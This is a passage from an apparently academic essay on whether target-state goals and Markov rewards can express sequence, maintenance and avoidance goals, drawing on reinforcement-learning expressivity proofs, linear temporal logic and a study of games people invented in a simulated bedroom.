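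Some research has also moved the other way. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) uses a language model to turn a goal in plain English into a short program that scores the whole record of a simulation. One example goal is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion, which combines a target state with an avoidance goal. The program returns success or failure and a number between 0 and 1 for partial progress. These results can be used to search for a shot that satisfies the goal, which is a different task from training one policy to accept any such goal. These are individual papers rather than a count, so they do not establish how far the balance has moved.

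Target states are common for practical reasons. Researchers can use the distance from the target as a reward without further work, and they can relabel any state an agent reaches as a goal. Zhang and colleagues add that a user can change a state goal without redefining a complete reward function. Since none of these reasons is that agents failed to learn other goals, the scarcity of other goals in the surveys is poor evidence that agents could not pursue them. However, the twenty systems that reach target features mostly give defenders of the orthogonality thesis repeated evidence for one kind of goal.

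### Games invented in a simulated bedroom

People's goals are a useful comparison, because people are intelligent agents and nobody had to choose their goals for ease of training. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) collected playful goals. The researchers built a three-dimensional simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and paid people recruited online to invent a game in it. Each game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room, and include a scoring system. Participants explored the room, described their game in writing, and could then play it and revise it. This took 44 minutes on average. After exclusions, 98 games remained.

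They translated each game by hand into a program that takes a record of play and returns a score. The programming language has operators for conditions that must be true once, throughout a period, or at the end. A throw, for example, is a sequence of three conditions between some moment $i$ and a later moment $j$:

$$p(s_i),\qquad q(s_k)\ \text{ for all } i<k<j,\qquad r(s_j)$$

Here $p$ means that the player is holding the ball, $q$ that the ball is moving and nobody is holding it, and $r$ that the ball is in the bin. The point of the game is to throw the ball into the bin, but a test on the final state can't distinguish this from walking over and putting it there.

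The games also included the other kinds of goal. One throwing rule was to get a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk, which contains two avoidance goals. If a player had to put the bin on the bed before starting, the program could require the bin to stay there for the whole game, which is a maintenance goal. Scoring rules could count every success, one success per object, or only successes in different positions. There were also plain target states, such as towers of blocks.

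Davidson and colleagues found 126 distinct expressions that combine a time operator with a condition. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. The most common, used 62 times, described an object moving while nobody held it. These figures count expressions rather than games, so they do not show what share of games would be impossible to score from the final state alone. They also depend partly on the programming language, in which even "the player is holding a ball" needs a time operator.

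The instructions also affected the results. Every game needed a scoring system, and people who have to keep score may think of repeated throws more readily than of a single thing to build, even though, as Davidson and colleagues reply, a designer can score any goal by awarding a point for achieving it. The one-player rule excluded socially defined goals, and the researchers left out games that needed too much subjective interpretation. They also say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. The study is good evidence that people readily invent goals about how events unfold, but it does not estimate how common such goals are in everyday life.

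Software can check most of the goals in the study. The researchers wrote an interpreter that follows a recording of play, tracks which conditions the player has met, and awards points. They also built a system that generated 2,000 new games. For 1,515 of them, every part occurred at least once across 382 recordings of people playing in the room. A separate group of 100 people rated a sample of games. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the participants' games and generated games of similar types, but they rated generated games of unfamiliar types as less human-like and less fun to play.

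Designers can therefore state goals about sequences and limits precisely enough for a machine to score them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) class such programs as more expressive than Markov reward functions. Davidson and colleagues leave giving agents such rich goals to future work. They say that current systems that set their own goals mostly use positions of agents and objects or short descriptions in language, with a few limited mechanisms for handling time.

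### Goals to approach and goals to avoid

Psychologists have long treated avoidance as a basic part of having goals. Elliot and Fryer (2008), quoted by Colas and colleagues, define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is "committed to approach or avoid". Many marathon runners have both an approach goal of finishing the race and an avoidance goal of not getting injured. The avoidance goal changes how they pursue the approach goal, for instance by making them lengthen their practice runs gradually.

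Colas and colleagues give the full definition in one place but shorten it to "committed to approach" in their list of key terms. When they apply the definition to reinforcement learning, they treat maximizing reward as a form of approach. A designer can still discourage an outcome by penalizing it, but in most of the systems Colas and colleagues classify, the goal input itself specifies something to approach.

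Some avoidance goals can be reworded as goals of achieving something. Abel and Ho observe that eating out less and cooking at home more are similar goals, though the second may be easier to plan for, because a person can start from one dish instead of thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Other avoidance goals can't be reworded this way. Someone who never wants the bath to overflow can succeed with it full, half full or empty, so they aren't trying to get the bathroom into any particular state.

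Human goals are also direct evidence about which goals are possible, at least at a human level of intelligence. If people can want to do things in a certain order, keep a condition in place, or avoid an accident on the way, then intelligence at that level does not restrict an agent to wanting target states. The evidence is weaker for final goals, because a participant who spends half an hour throwing balls at a bin probably does not value getting balls into it for its own sake, and these participants were also paid at least $10.

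Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket's car park. His car looks the same in the last space as it would have on his first visit, so whether he has succeeded depends on where he parked before. The goal is about as arbitrary as Bostrom's example of counting the sand on Boracay. A critic like Heylighen could reply that such hobbies grow out of ordinary human values, such as curiosity and the pleasure of completing a set. If so, Wild's project doesn't show that an intelligent agent could care about parking spaces and nothing else.

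## Proofs about what target states and rewards can express

Researchers have mostly given agents target states for convenience. Whether target states could also express the other goals people have is a separate question that can be partly answered with mathematics.

In an environment with four states, an agent can have 4 goals of reaching a single state and $2^4-1=15$ goals of reaching any state in a given non-empty set. If it can choose from three actions in each state, there are $3^4=81$ deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state. If a task is defined as a *set of acceptable policies*, with all other policies counted as bad, there are $2^{81}-1$ non-empty sets, or about $2.4\times10^{24}$.

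The count alone does not settle the question. Most of those lists are arbitrary and can be stated only by going through the policies one by one, so they fail the standard for a goal that ruled out the made-to-measure function $U$. The number of target sets also depends on how the designer describes the states. Adding one yes/no memory to the four states makes eight states and raises the number of target sets from 15 to 255. A large count can also mislead. There are infinitely many ways to attach rewards to four states, but rewards still cannot express every list.

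### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this last point. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- an ordering of policies, which may rank some above others and leave the rest unranked;
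- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as preferring to reach the goal safely within thirty steps but also accepting a sub-goal within twenty.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set earns the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. It expresses an ordering if the returns match the ranking. The theorem is that, for each of the three forms, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function expresses. Abel and Ho later restated this informally as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with a single state Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by rewarding the acceptable actions with 1 and the others with 0.

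Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the expected number of times the policy collects that reward, with later times counting for less. The weights depend only on the environment and the policy, so the requirement that every good policy beat every bad one becomes a set of linear inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. Standard software can find a solution or show that none exists. For each data point, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, by default in environments with four states and three actions. The share of sets that a reward function could express was below one in nearly all cases. It fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may apply only to the environments they chose.

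The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks extend beyond a few contrived examples. But a random list of policies seldom corresponds to a goal a person could describe, so the experiment does not show how many of the goals people would want are inexpressible.

### One room vacuumed and the other mopped

In the proof's central example, an agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose a household robot works in the kitchen and the hall on alternate days, on a timetable it cannot affect. Each day it either vacuums or mops. The owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and doesn't mind which is which.

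Write $V_{12}$ for the expected return of vacuuming the kitchen and mopping the hall, and likewise for the other three policies. Let $d_K$ and $d_H$ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two rooms. The timetable fixes both, so they are the same for every policy, and

$$V_{ij}=d_K\,r_K(i)+d_H\,r_H(j)$$

where $r_K(i)$ is the reward for doing job $i$ in the kitchen and $r_H(j)$ the reward for doing job $j$ in the hall. Adding up the two policies that do the same job everywhere gives each of the four rewards once, and so does adding up the two mixed policies:

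$$V_{11}+V_{22}=V_{12}+V_{21}$$

If the designer makes both mixed policies optimal, with value $V^*$, the right-hand side is $2V^*$. Neither $V_{11}$ nor $V_{22}$ can exceed $V^*$, so both must equal $V^*$. All four policies are then optimal, so these rewards give the robot no reason to avoid mopping both rooms.

The task would still be inexpressible if the two mixed policies only had to beat the other two, without being equal to each other. The right-hand side would then be larger than the left, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues add that the task stays inexpressible for any choice of transitions or discount.

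A reward can express some other tasks only under the relaxed requirement. If the owner wants at least one room vacuumed, three of the four policies are acceptable, and by the same equation they cannot all be optimal unless mopping both rooms is optimal too. But a reward of 1 for vacuuming in either room ranks all three above mopping both.

Rewards can also produce either mixed policy on its own. A reward of 1 each for vacuuming the kitchen and mopping the hall makes that combination the best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy, some reward function makes it optimal. But rewards cannot express that the owner likes both mixed policies equally and dislikes the alternatives. They can make the robot behave acceptably, but its goal would be narrower than the owner's.

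### Adding memory to the state

The difficulty disappears if the state includes a record of what the robot did first. This is *state augmentation*, and for a run of two days that begins in the kitchen it needs only three states:

| State | Reward for vacuuming | Reward for mopping |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, nothing recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, kitchen vacuumed | 0 | 1 |
| Hall, kitchen mopped | 1 | 0 |

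The robot now earns a reward on the second day exactly when it has done one job in each room. This is still a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action, but it is defined on a larger set of states. The designer could also record the second job and make the task a target-state goal of finishing the two days in either "kitchen vacuumed, hall mopped" or "kitchen mopped, hall vacuumed".

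The number of states can grow quickly when each state has to record more of the past. If the grid robot had to visit every tile, as Gareth Wild had to park in every space, its state would need to include which tiles it had already visited. The robot could be standing on any of 16 tiles and may or may not have visited each of the other 15, so the 16 original states become $16\times2^{15}=524{,}288$. Someone also has to know in advance which facts about the past matter.

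Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe the extreme case, in which the reward can depend on the entire history. If $u(h)$ is the value of a history $h$, the reward for adding a step $t$ is the improvement it brings:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

The rewards then add up to the value of the whole run, whatever the goal was. But an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them. With state augmentation, as with unrestricted preferences over histories, there is also a risk of counting any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. State augmentation is most informative when the record added to the state is small and someone can explain its purpose.

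### Where target states fall short of rewards

On the plain grid, with nothing added to the states, target sets are less expressive than Markov rewards. Suppose the owner wants the robot at (4,4) but would accept (1,4) as second best. A run ends when the robot reaches either state, with a reward of 1 for (4,4) and 0.5 for (1,4). The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. From (2,4), the robot can reach (4,4) in two moves, which is worth 0.9, or (1,4) in one, which is worth 0.5. It therefore goes to (4,4), but if someone blocks that corner, it goes to (1,4) instead.

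No target set produces this behaviour. If both tiles are in the set, they count equally and the robot goes to the nearer one. If only (4,4) is in the set and the robot finds that corner blocked, it has no reason to prefer (1,4) to any other tile. A target set only divides states into success and failure, while rewards can also express degrees of success and penalties for what happens on the way.

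Abel and colleagues illustrate the second advantage with a small grid that contains a flag and a fire. The agent slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent tried to move at right angles to the dangerous direction and relied on slipping to make progress. The researchers used their algorithm to design a reward function for these policies, and an agent trained on it soon learned one of them. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, deviated slightly from the acceptable policies because that reward favours somewhat different ones.

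### Turning a reward into a target state

However, a designer who can change the environment can convert any discounted Markov reward on states into the goal of reaching a success state. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer makes the run end with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. If it ends in state $s$, the agent moves to the success state with probability $r(s)$ and to a failure state otherwise.

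The run is still going at step $t$, counting from 0, with probability $\gamma^t$. It therefore ends successfully at that step with probability $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)\,r(s_t)$, and the total chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-\gamma)\,r(s_t)\right]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\right]$$

The last expectation is the ordinary discounted return. As $1-\gamma$ is a fixed positive number, a policy has a better chance of success exactly when it has a higher expected return. For example, take rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, followed by zeros, with $\gamma=0.9$. The return is $1+0+0.81\times0.5=1.405$. In the altered environment, the same run goes as follows:

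| Step | Reward | Chance that the run ends here | Chance that it ends here in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.0405 |
| All later steps | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |

The chances in the last column add up to 0.1405, which is one tenth of the return. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work that also replaced a discount with a chance of stopping, or termination probability.

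Intuitively, it is as if an inspector arrives at a random moment and marks the robot on its current state. To pass, the robot has to spend as much time as possible in good states and reach them early in case the inspector arrives early. Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1 need rescaling first. Rescaling preserves the ranking if runs have no natural end, so the grid robot would have to stay on its target tile and keep collecting the reward for being there.

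Even some open-ended goals can have a target state in this way. An agent that wants paperclips can have a reward equal to its production rate divided by the highest possible rate. This works only if there is a highest rate and later paperclips count for less. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which wants the largest total over the whole future, meets neither condition.

However, the success state contains the goal, because the designer has to build the numbers $r(s)$ into the environment's transitions. A different reward function therefore needs a different altered environment, or at least its own success state. One environment can serve many reward functions if each run ends by recording the final state $s$ and a random number $x$ between 0 and 1. The target for reward function $r$ is then the set of all endings with $x\le r(s)$. But these targets are as complicated as the reward functions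 they replace, and an agent would have to accept them as goals.

The conversion therefore shows that target-state goals *can* be very expressive, but it doesn't show that agents trained on ordinary targets have any of this range. A robot that can reach all sixteen tiles has had no practice at maximizing its chance of getting a yes from the inspector. The altered task would probably also be harder to learn, because each run now gives the robot a single, partly random yes or no instead of a reward at every step.

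### What a goal must be like for a reward to express it

The conversion applies to goals that a Markov reward already expresses. Bowling and colleagues set out to say exactly which goals those are. Their starting point is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. Such preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

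1. *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
4. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
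5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. In terms of $u$, the fifth axiom says that for any step $t$ and prospects $A$ and $B$,

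$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr)$$

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The vacuuming and mopping task breaks the fifth axiom. Let $A$ be mopping the hall and $B$ vacuuming it. If the robot has just vacuumed the kitchen, the owner prefers $A$, so by the equation $u(A)$ must be greater than $u(B)$. If the robot has just mopped the kitchen, the owner prefers $B$, so $u(B)$ must be greater than $u(A)$. The factor $\gamma(t)$ can weaken a preference but never reverse it. If the state records which job the robot did first, being in the hall after vacuuming the kitchen and being there after mopping it are different situations, and the contradiction goes away.

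A task that rewards cannot express does not always show a limit on the goals they can express. Abel's team also described a task that accepts only one of two policies, although the two differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies lead to identical histories, so on Bowling's account no goal could favour one over the other.

Breaking one of the first four axioms is more serious because memory does not help. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives happiness and justice as values that some philosophers regard as incomparable. An agent that holds both and refuses to rank them, even as equal, violates completeness. No reward function can represent its preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

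### Limits, risks and possibilities

Skalse and Abate studied three families of practical tasks. They required a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just to pick out the best one, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. This stricter requirement suits the orthogonality thesis, which covers more or less any level of intelligence, because an agent too limited to find the best policy needs a correct ranking of the policies it can find.

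Tasks in the first family have several objectives. The designer might rank the objectives strictly by priority, judge each policy by its lowest score on any objective, or maximize one objective while keeping another above a threshold. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can express such a task only if the task is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives. None of these three rules is equivalent to a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases.

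Colas and colleagues' example of fast walking within a power limit shows why. Suppose a robot can walk fast, using 12 units of power per run, or slowly, using 4, and its average use must not exceed 10. Always walking fast exceeds the limit, so always walking slowly is better. But choosing between fast and slow by a coin flip before each run uses 8 units on average, which is within the limit, and is faster than always walking slowly. Mixing each option equally with slow walking therefore reverses the preference, which violates independence. This reversal cannot happen under any reward function, however much of the past it takes into account, because the score of a coin flip is the average of the two options' scores.

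The result depends on the limit applying to the average across runs. If it applied to every run, the designer could include the power used so far in the state and treat any total above 10 as failure. The coin flip would no longer help, since half the runs would fail.

The second family concerns risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists often represent such caution by applying a function to the total reward that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as the square root. The first policy then scores $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, while the gamble averages $\tfrac12\sqrt{11}\approx1.66$.

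No second Markov reward has a total that is the square root of the first's, at least for discounts of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical cases. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. They note that an exception is possible when the environment rules out most trajectories, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail.

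Memory solves this problem, because the value of a gamble depends on what the agent has already earned. If the state includes the running total, the designer can reward each step with the increase in the square root of the total. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1, and wants a predictable total. It should choose the number it did not receive, so it has to remember which one it received. Other attitudes to risk violate independence. For instance, people's choice between two gambles can change when an experimenter alters a part common to both, and a reward cannot express such a pattern even with a record of the past.

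The third family consists of what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent *could* do as well as on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Suppose some doors on the robot's grid open in only one direction. With a floor plan, the designer can list the tiles from which the robot cannot get back to (1,1) and attach a penalty to each. The list would be wrong for a floor with different doors. Skalse and Abate proved that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal task, but no ordinary reward does so in all environments, unless the task never really depended on what the agent could do.

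In a related result, Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. This matters for the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because a goal that needs a new reward function for each environment is not yet one that a single agent can pursue across them. Adding the environment's layout to the state would solve this, but only for an agent that already has the layout.

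The limits that Skalse and Abate proved apply to one way of writing goals down. Machines may still be able to learn the tasks in question, and Skalse and Abate list specialized algorithms for strict priorities, thresholds, risk and some modal tasks.

### Comparing languages for goals

If Markov rewards are too narrow, a designer might look for a single language that covers everything. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 candidates. One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The researchers found no simple ladder. Each of these five can express a task that the other four cannot:

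- regularized reinforcement learning, which adds a term for how the policy spreads its choices over actions;
- nonlinear functions of a Markov reward's total;
- reward machines, which are reward rules with a small built-in memory;
- linear temporal logic;
- the long-run average of a reward.

Some of the 17 languages, such as arbitrary rankings of all policies, can express everything that the languages below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody could optimize these in general. The most expressive languages are also the least informative about the orthogonality thesis, since an arbitrary ranking of policies is hardly different from the lists counted at the beginning.

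Abel and Ho include a table of goal languages, which they describe as incomplete. It rates them against Markov rewards:

| Rating | Goal languages |
|---|---|
| Same as Markov reward | First-order logic, as in classical planning; distributional methods, which track the whole spread of possible returns |
| More expressive | Average reward; risk-sensitive goals; constrained goals; strict priorities; satisficing, or aiming for "good enough"; Blackwell optimality, or being best for every discount close enough to 1 |
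| More expressive, including about time | Temporal logic; reward-producing programs |

A goal in classical planning is typically a yes/no test on states, as a target set is, so the first row treats target states and Markov rewards as equally expressive. This is correct if the designer may alter the environment, as in the conversion to a success state. On the unaltered grid, target states are less expressive, as the example of the robot with a second-best tile shows. The "more expressive" label also omits the differences that Subramani and colleagues found, since temporal logic and average reward can each express tasks that the other can't.

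### Which gaps are peculiar to target states

Sorting the examples by what it would take to express them separates the weaknesses of target states from those of rewards:

| Goal | Target set on plain states | Markov reward on plain states | What would make it expressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) if possible, otherwise (1,4) | No | Yes | For target sets, a random ending with a success state |
| One room vacuumed, the other mopped | No | No | A record of the first job |
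| A good total with little risk (square root) | No | No | A running total |
| Always able to get back to (1,1) | No | In one known environment | A map |
| Fast walking within an average power limit | No | No | A different kind of objective |
| Happiness and justice, left unranked | No | No | A different kind of objective |

Only the first row shows a weakness specific to target states. Rewards can express degrees of success, but target sets can do so only if the environment is altered. In the next three rows, target states and Markov rewards mostly fail because the state leaves out something the goal depends on. Adding the missing information helps both, and a designer who can also add a success state loses nothing by using targets instead of rewards, provided the rewards are bounded and discounted. No reward can express the goals in the last two rows either.

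The objection that goal-conditioned agents only ever pursue target states is therefore weaker than it first appears. An agent that could reach any achievable target in *any* environment, including environments with added records and random endings, could pursue a very wide range of goals. But the agents of Schaul, Andrychowicz and their colleagues learned to reach targets in particular environments without these additions. The proofs don't establish how much of its skill an agent would keep when the number of states grows from 16 to half a million, and finding out would require training one.

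## Proofs about sequences, maintenance and avoidance goals

Many of the goals that cause trouble for target states concern time: one job before another, a room kept warm all winter, a bath that never overflows. Computer scientists write such goals in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language they first used to verify that systems behave as intended. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run. It starts from statements about the present state, such as "the robot is on tile (4,4)", joins them with *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *not* (¬), and adds four operators for time:

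| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step | The light is on one step from now |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true at some point | The robot reaches its charger |
| G p ("always") | p is true at every step | The living room stays between 19 and 21 degrees |
| p U q ("until") | q becomes true at some point, and p stays true until then | The lid stays on until the pan is on the table |

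A target-state goal has the form F p, a maintenance goal G p, and an avoidance goal G ¬p. In this logic, avoidance is therefore a kind of maintenance, where the condition to maintain is that p is false. Operators can also be nested. For example, FG p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true, as when a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature and keeps it there.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three classic control problems in this way. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is G *up*, driving a car to a goal on a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is FG *up*. So learning agents have long had maintenance goals, but each was a single task rather than part of a goal space from which a user can choose.

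### Turning a sequence into a place to reach

Enlarge the robot's grid to five by five, which makes 25 tiles. Let A be the north-west corner (1,5), B the north-east corner (5,5), and C the tile (3,5), halfway between them along the north wall. The goal is to visit A, then B, and to avoid C until then:

$$\neg C\ \mathsf{U}\ \bigl(A\wedge(\neg C\ \mathsf{U}\ B)\bigr)$$

An *automaton* can keep track of progress towards this goal. It is a simple machine with a few internal states, and it changes state according to the tile the robot stands on. Four states are enough here:

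| Present state | Robot on A | Robot on B | Robot on C | Any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to come | B to come | no change | Failed | no change |
| B to come | no change | Done | Failed | no change |
| Done | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Failed | no change | no change | no change | no change |

We can treat the tile and the automaton's state as one combined state. There are 25 × 4 = 100 combined states, and in 25 of them the automaton is at "Done". The robot satisfies the original goal exactly when it reaches one of those 25, so a goal about order and avoidance has become a target-state goal in a larger space. The best move can differ between combined states that share a tile. On (2,5), the robot should go west if it has yet to reach A. Once only B remains, it should go south, because the direct route east runs through C.

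In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025), the goal input is an automaton, and a single policy has to handle a whole collection of them. The reward is 1 for reaching the accepting end state, −1 for reaching the rejecting one, and 0 otherwise. The goal input changes during the run, whereas in ordinary goal-conditioned learning it stays the same until the agent succeeds. For example, after the robot visits A, the input becomes the automaton for the remaining task, reaching B while avoiding C.

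This widens the goal space quickly. With three different tiles, the pattern "visit one, then another, avoiding a third" gives 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 goals. Adding the 600 half-finished versions, success and failure makes 14,402 possible inputs. Pairing each input with each of the 25 tiles gives 360,050 combinations for the policy to handle, compared with 625 for a robot that only has to reach tiles on the same grid.

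The construction extends to every LTL goal, although goals about endless runs take an extra step. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that one first finds the *winning set*, the combined states from which some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal then equals the highest achievable probability of reaching that set. The set depends on which transitions are possible, but not on their probabilities.

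So a great many goals about time are target-state goals in an enlarged state space, as with the records of the past that state augmentation adds. But something has to keep track of the added information. The robot above receives the automaton's state at every step, and something outside the robot has to recognize A, B and C and update the automaton correctly. A robot that saw only its own tile would have to remember for itself whether it had been to A.

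An engineer might try to get the same behaviour from the old tile-reaching robot by giving it A as a goal and then B. The robot would take the shortest route along the wall and run over C. Giving it the waypoints (1,4), (5,4) and (5,5) would take it from A to B without touching C in six moves, the fewest possible. But the avoidance part of the goal would then be in the planner that chose the waypoints.

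Yalcinkaya and colleagues call such two-level designs inherently suboptimal, because the policy that carries out each leg is short-sighted. If a robot has to fetch a cup from either of two cupboards and bring it to the table, a policy given only the current leg will send it to the nearer cupboard, even if the other one is next to the table. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept this. The planner and the robot together form an agent with a temporally extended goal, and the thesis doesn't require one network to represent the whole goal. The inefficiency matters mainly for the stronger claim that no goal makes an agent less efficient.

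### Goals that no finite run completes

The reduction works less neatly for maintenance, because of when a run can settle whether the agent has succeeded:

| Goal | Success is certain | Failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually p | when p becomes true | never |
| Always p | never | when p becomes false |
| p at some point within 100 steps | when p becomes true | after 100 steps |
| p throughout 100 steps | after 100 steps | when p becomes false |

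A robot told to stay on A forever can still fail after a million successful steps. The automaton for this goal has a rejecting end state but no accepting one, so there is never a point at which to reward success. Hindsight relabelling has the same difficulty, because any finite run can be relabelled as a success at reaching the state where it ended, but not as a success at an "always" goal.

Reaching the winning set is a target-state goal, but it is not enough to achieve a maintenance goal. For the living room, the set might contain every state in which the temperature is in range, the boiler works and there is unlimited fuel. A robot that reaches one of these states and then switches the boiler off has still failed. The agent needs one policy for getting into the set and another for staying there, and it learns only the first from experience of reaching states.

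The winning set can also be empty. Suppose that every step carries some risk of knocking the robot off A whatever it does. If the risk is 1 per cent, the robot is still on A after 100 steps with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.366$$

and after 1,000 steps with probability 0.00004. The chance of staying for ever is zero. It is also zero for a clumsy robot with a 50 per cent risk, so "always stay on A" ranks the two robots equally. A discounted reward of 1 for each step before the robot first leaves A does separate them. With a discount of 0.9, the careful robot expects about 9.2 and the clumsy one about 1.8. A deadline would separate them too. For practical purposes, then, a maintenance goal usually needs a time limit or a discount before it says anything useful about which agent is better.

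### The lowest chance of reaching a state

Avoidance has a further complication. An agent avoids C in exactly those runs in which it doesn't reach C, so the best chance of avoiding it is

$$\max_\pi P_\pi(\mathsf{G}\,\neg C)=1-\min_\pi P_\pi(\mathsf{F}\,C)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies. If a policy runs a 1 per cent risk at each step, it reaches C within 100 steps with probability 0.634 and avoids it with probability 0.366. Working out one number gives the other, but finding the policy that makes the first number as *small* as possible is a different problem from finding the one that makes it as large as possible. Training on target states only ever asks for the second.

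If a robot trained to reach C tries to avoid it by picking whichever action looks worst for reaching it, the robot can end up at C anyway. Suppose the robot stands at a junction. On the left is a one-way corridor that ends on C after ten moves. On the right, one move away, is a tile next to C where the robot can stand still indefinitely. With a discount of 0.9, a value function trained on reaching C gives the left-hand route a value of $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ and the right-hand route a value of $0.9^2=0.81$. A robot that minimizes this value enters the corridor and is then certain to arrive at C. The values are correct, but they apply to a robot that tries to reach C after this first move.

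A value function for reaching C gives some information about safety. If even the best attempt to reach C would almost always fail, C is not much of a danger. But a high value doesn't show whether the robot could easily avoid C.

Designers can turn avoidance into a target-state goal by including the time and a record of any accident in the state. "Still safe after 100 steps" is then a set of states. With 24 tiles other than C and a clock that runs from 0 to 100, there are 24 × 101 = 2,424 safe states and one failure state. An agent trained to reach that target would learn to avoid C, but it would have to learn this from the new training, because its earlier training in going to tiles didn't require it.

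Discounting affects both kinds of goal. Palasamudram and colleagues note that standard goal-conditioned learning values a run that first reaches the target after $k$ steps at $\gamma^k$, while the goal "eventually" values it at 1. Suppose a safe route always reaches the target after 20 moves, and a shortcut reaches it after 5 moves half the time and otherwise wrecks the robot. The safe route is better for "eventually", but with a discount of 0.9 it has a value of $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$ and the shortcut has a value of $0.5\times0.9^5\approx0.30$, so the trained agent takes the shortcut. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation from reaching goals to discounted rewards preserves the best policies when the environment is unknown. The reverse conversion, from a discounted reward to a success state, does work.

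When the goal is to avoid accidents, discounting favours later accidents over earlier ones. Suppose a flood carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. A certain flood 50 steps away then has a discounted penalty of $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$, while a 1 per cent chance of a flood now has an expected penalty of 0.01. An agent trained on these rewards would accept the certain flood to avoid the 1 per cent risk.

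### Which of these goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

If agents could provably learn goals of reaching target states but not maintenance or avoidance goals, that would be evidence that target states have a special status. Yang and colleagues studied whether any algorithm can give a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee for an LTL goal. Under such a guarantee, the learned policy is very probably close to the best one after a number of trial steps calculable in advance from the size of the environment and the accuracy required. They proved that this guarantee is possible across all environments if and only if the goal is *finitary*, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has satisfied it.

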